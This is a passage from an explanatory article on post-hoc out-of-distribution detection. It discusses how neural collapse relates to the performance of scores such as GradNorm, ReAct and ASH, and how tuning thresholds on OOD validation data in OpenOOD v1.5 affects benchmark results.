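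Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and that average points in the same direction as the class's weights. One of their measures, which is zero when the averages and weights match exactly, was between 0.03 and 0.13 on the VGG-13 networks and 0.85 and 1.27 on the ViTs. They find that gradient-based scores are relatively stronger when collapse is weak.

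An experiment on the ViTs supports the idea that GradNorm depends on the geometry of the features. The researchers replaced the features h with their reconstruction from the main feature directions of the predicted class. This improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons and placed it in four top groups instead of one. However, the ViTs were pretrained and the VGG-13 networks weren't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

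They also trained a model to recommend scores from the collapse measurements alone, without any OOD data. Trained on VGG-13 networks, the model made useful recommendations for ResNet-18 networks trained on the same ID datasets. On 47 ImageNet models, its recommendations were no better than random lists of the same length. The geometry of the features is therefore related to which scores work, but nobody can yet use it to choose reliably between GradNorm, ReAct and MSP on a new ImageNet network.

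Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a larger study by Krumpl and colleagues, which compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. No detector was best for every training recipe. Average AUROC rose with ID accuracy up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation. ReAct's failure on the more accurate ResNet-50 fits this pattern but is far more extreme. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also mention a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure.

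### Choosing thresholds with OOD data

*OpenOOD v1.5* chooses the percentiles for methods such as ReAct and ASH that give the highest AUROC on separate validation images, some of them OOD. The OOD images come from 20 classes of TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks, and for ImageNet they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The validation and test categories do not overlap, but TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O also supply test sets. A real system would rarely have validation images so similar to the OOD inputs it will face.

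This gives tuned methods an advantage over MSP, energy and RAS, which have nothing to tune, and over GradNorm at its usual temperature of 1. But it doesn't seem to explain the ImageNet results. On the ResNet-50, SCALE improved energy's AUROC by 4.9 points on OpenImage-O, its smallest gain on any of the five sets. ReAct gained 2.8 points there and 5.7 on iNaturalist.

These methods can also fail after tuning on images similar to the test images. On CIFAR-10, ASH-B was tuned on some TinyImageNet classes and tested on others, and its AUROC was 76.6%, compared with 88.8% for energy.

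Some of these failures must come from the range of settings the researchers searched. ReAct with a high enough limit clips nothing, and ASH-P with p = 0 prunes nothing, so both can reproduce the energy score exactly. ASH-P's 16.89% on ConvNeXt-B is therefore a failure of the usual pruning levels, since no pruning would have given 59.36%. Similarly, a very high limit would have brought ReAct's FPR95 on Bitterwolf and colleagues' ResNet-50 back from 97.4% to 77.9%. Without OOD examples, however, a user cannot be sure when to turn off clipping or pruning.
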